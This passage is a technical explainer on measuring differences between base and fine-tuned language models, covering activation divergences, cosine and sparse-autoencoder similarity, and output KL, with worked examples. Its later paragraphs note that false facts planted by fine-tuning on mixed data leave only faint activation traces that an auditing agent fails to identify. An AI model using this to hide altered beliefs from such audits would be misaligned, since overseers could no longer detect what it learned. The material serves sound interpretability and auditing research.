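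They describe their covariances as exact because they computed them from every token in a batch. The covariances are exact for that batch, but they still have sampling error as estimates for text in general.

The table shows these measures for the earlier outlier example, with zero means and exactly known covariances. Model A has one variance of 1,000,000 and 4,095 variances of 1. Model B differs from it either in the outlier variance or in the other 4,095.

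| Measure | Outlier variance halved in B | All other variances doubled in B |
|---|---|---|
| KL(B‖A), in nats | 0.10 | 628 |
| Squared Fréchet distance | 85,800 | 703 |
| Distance between sorted eigenvalues | 500,000 | 64 |
| Spectrum JS, in nats | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

KL is far larger for doubling everything except the outlier than for halving the outlier, while the Fréchet distance and the eigenvalue distance are larger for halving the outlier. Spectrum JS is the same for both changes because they lead to the same proportions. A paper that reports a "JS divergence of activations" therefore needs to state whether it compared densities or spectra.

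### Similar activations with different features

Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is another common summary and can make two models look nearly identical. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) describes fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B separately on logical inference, arithmetic, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. Chopra compared activations at three layers before and after training, using 100 test examples per task (13 for tool calling).

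The average cosine similarity never fell below 0.960. Chopra then passed both sets of activations through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model. The cosine similarity between the resulting feature vectors was much lower. For logical inference at layer 22, it was 0.557, compared with 0.960 for the activations themselves. (The introduction gives 0.509 for the features.)

A cosine similarity of 0.96 can occur with a large Gaussian KL divergence. Suppose every activation has a length of about 100, and the standard deviation is 1 along some direction perpendicular to the mean. A shift of 29 along that direction gives a cosine similarity of 0.96 but adds about 420 nats to the KL. Cosine similarity uses the whole activation, including any large constant part that both models share, whereas KL measures the shift relative to how much activations usually vary in that direction.

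The autoencoder's feature similarity also depends on the autoencoder's design and training. The autoencoder first subtracts a constant vector learned in training, which can remove much of what the two activations have in common. It then sets every feature below a threshold to zero, so a small change in the activation can switch a feature on or off. Because it learned its features from the original model, it may also describe the tuned model less well. The low similarity shows that the change in activations affects these features, but it doesn't show that the model's behaviour changed by a similar amount.

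Chopra also studied how the difference between the two models varies from token to token, after subtracting its average. At layer 7, one direction accounted for 68% to 79% of this variance for three of the tasks. At layer 22, the leading direction accounted for only 17% to 33%. If changes in early layers are usually this concentrated, projecting onto the leading directions of the difference could capture them with few dimensions, as long as the directions are chosen on separate texts. But a few tokens with massive activations could also produce this pattern.

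The layer that seems to have changed most can depend on the measure. Chopra concludes that safety training, unlike the other tasks, affects early layers more than late ones, because the analysis found 30 altered features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. However, the analysis selected ten features for each unusual direction, so these counts reflect only three unusual directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Measured by the cosine similarity of either activations or features, safety training changed layer 22 more than layer 7.

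### From activations to outputs

Researchers often compare two models' outputs by computing the KL between their next-token probabilities for the same text and averaging it over many texts. This output KL compares the models' predictions text by text, while a divergence between activation distributions doesn't depend on which text produced which activation. Either can therefore be large when the other is close to zero.

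Suppose half of a set of questions have the answer "yes" and half "no", and model A gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99. Model B has the same output weights, but it produces A's "yes" activations for the "no" questions and A's "no" activations for the "yes" questions. The two activation distributions are identical, so every divergence between them is zero. But model B is almost always wrong, and the output KL is 4.5 nats per question.

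Conversely, we can apply any invertible matrix to the last layer's activations and its inverse to the output weights without changing the outputs, yet the Gaussian KL between the old and new activations can be as large as we like.

Even with identical output weights, a small output KL doesn't guarantee similar activations. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and we measure activations along the direction that decides between them, in units of the difference between the tokens' log-probabilities. Model A's activations have mean 20 and standard deviation 1. If model B doubles every activation, KL(B‖A) for the activations along this direction is about 200 nats. But the output KL is below one ten-millionth of a nat, because both models give the same token a probability of almost 1.

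For small changes, we can write the two quantities side by side. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector $\delta$ to the last position's activation on every text and leaves later layers unchanged. Then

$$\text{Gaussian KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta, \qquad \text{output KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G\,\delta .$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations, and $G$ is the average over texts of $J^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top)J$, where $p$ is the vector of next-token probabilities and $J$ describes how the logits respond to a small change in the activation. Gaussian KL gives more weight to shifts in directions where the activations normally vary little, while output KL gives more weight to shifts in directions that strongly affect the prediction, and these weights need not agree in general.

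The matrix $G$ also depends on how certain the model is. If the model is choosing between two tokens and a shift raises the log-odds of one by 1, the output KL is 0.12 nats when the tokens were equally likely, but only 0.0004 nats when that token already had probability 0.999. An internal change that matters on difficult texts can therefore have almost no effect on easy ones.

The only firm guarantee applies at the last layer. If the two models have the same output weights, the true KL between their last-layer activations limits how much the overall frequency of any next token can change. By Pinsker's inequality, a true KL of 0.01 nats allows a change of at most about 7 percentage points. This could be useful for limiting changes in, for example, the share of answers that begin with a refusal. But it doesn't limit changes in which texts get a refusal, as the yes-or-no example shows. A Gaussian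 KL of 0.01 doesn't provide the same guarantee, because it can underestimate the true KL.

Minder and colleagues tested whether a measured difference between models affects the output. They ran the original and fine-tuned models side by side on the same text and replaced the fine-tuned model's activation with the original model's, only along the direction of the average shift. On the fine-tuning documents, this made the predictions worse in all three fine-tuned models they tested, so the shift was helping those predictions. On unrelated text, it improved the predictions of the Qwen and Llama models, which suggests that the shift was a form of overfitting. It made the Gemma model's predictions on unrelated text slightly worse, but so did replacing other directions.

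In the same study, adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning documents made the traces in the mean much weaker. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify what the models had learned. The Llama model also learned the false facts less well with mixed data, but this loss was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models. A small mean shift is therefore not reassuring, because a model can acquire new false beliefs that leave only a faint trace in its average activation on unrelated text.

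A divergence that clearly exceeds its chance baseline is good evidence that two models process the chosen texts differently at that layer. It doesn't show how much their answers differ, or whether one model's answers are better than the other's. Finding that out requires measuring the outputs on the same texts.
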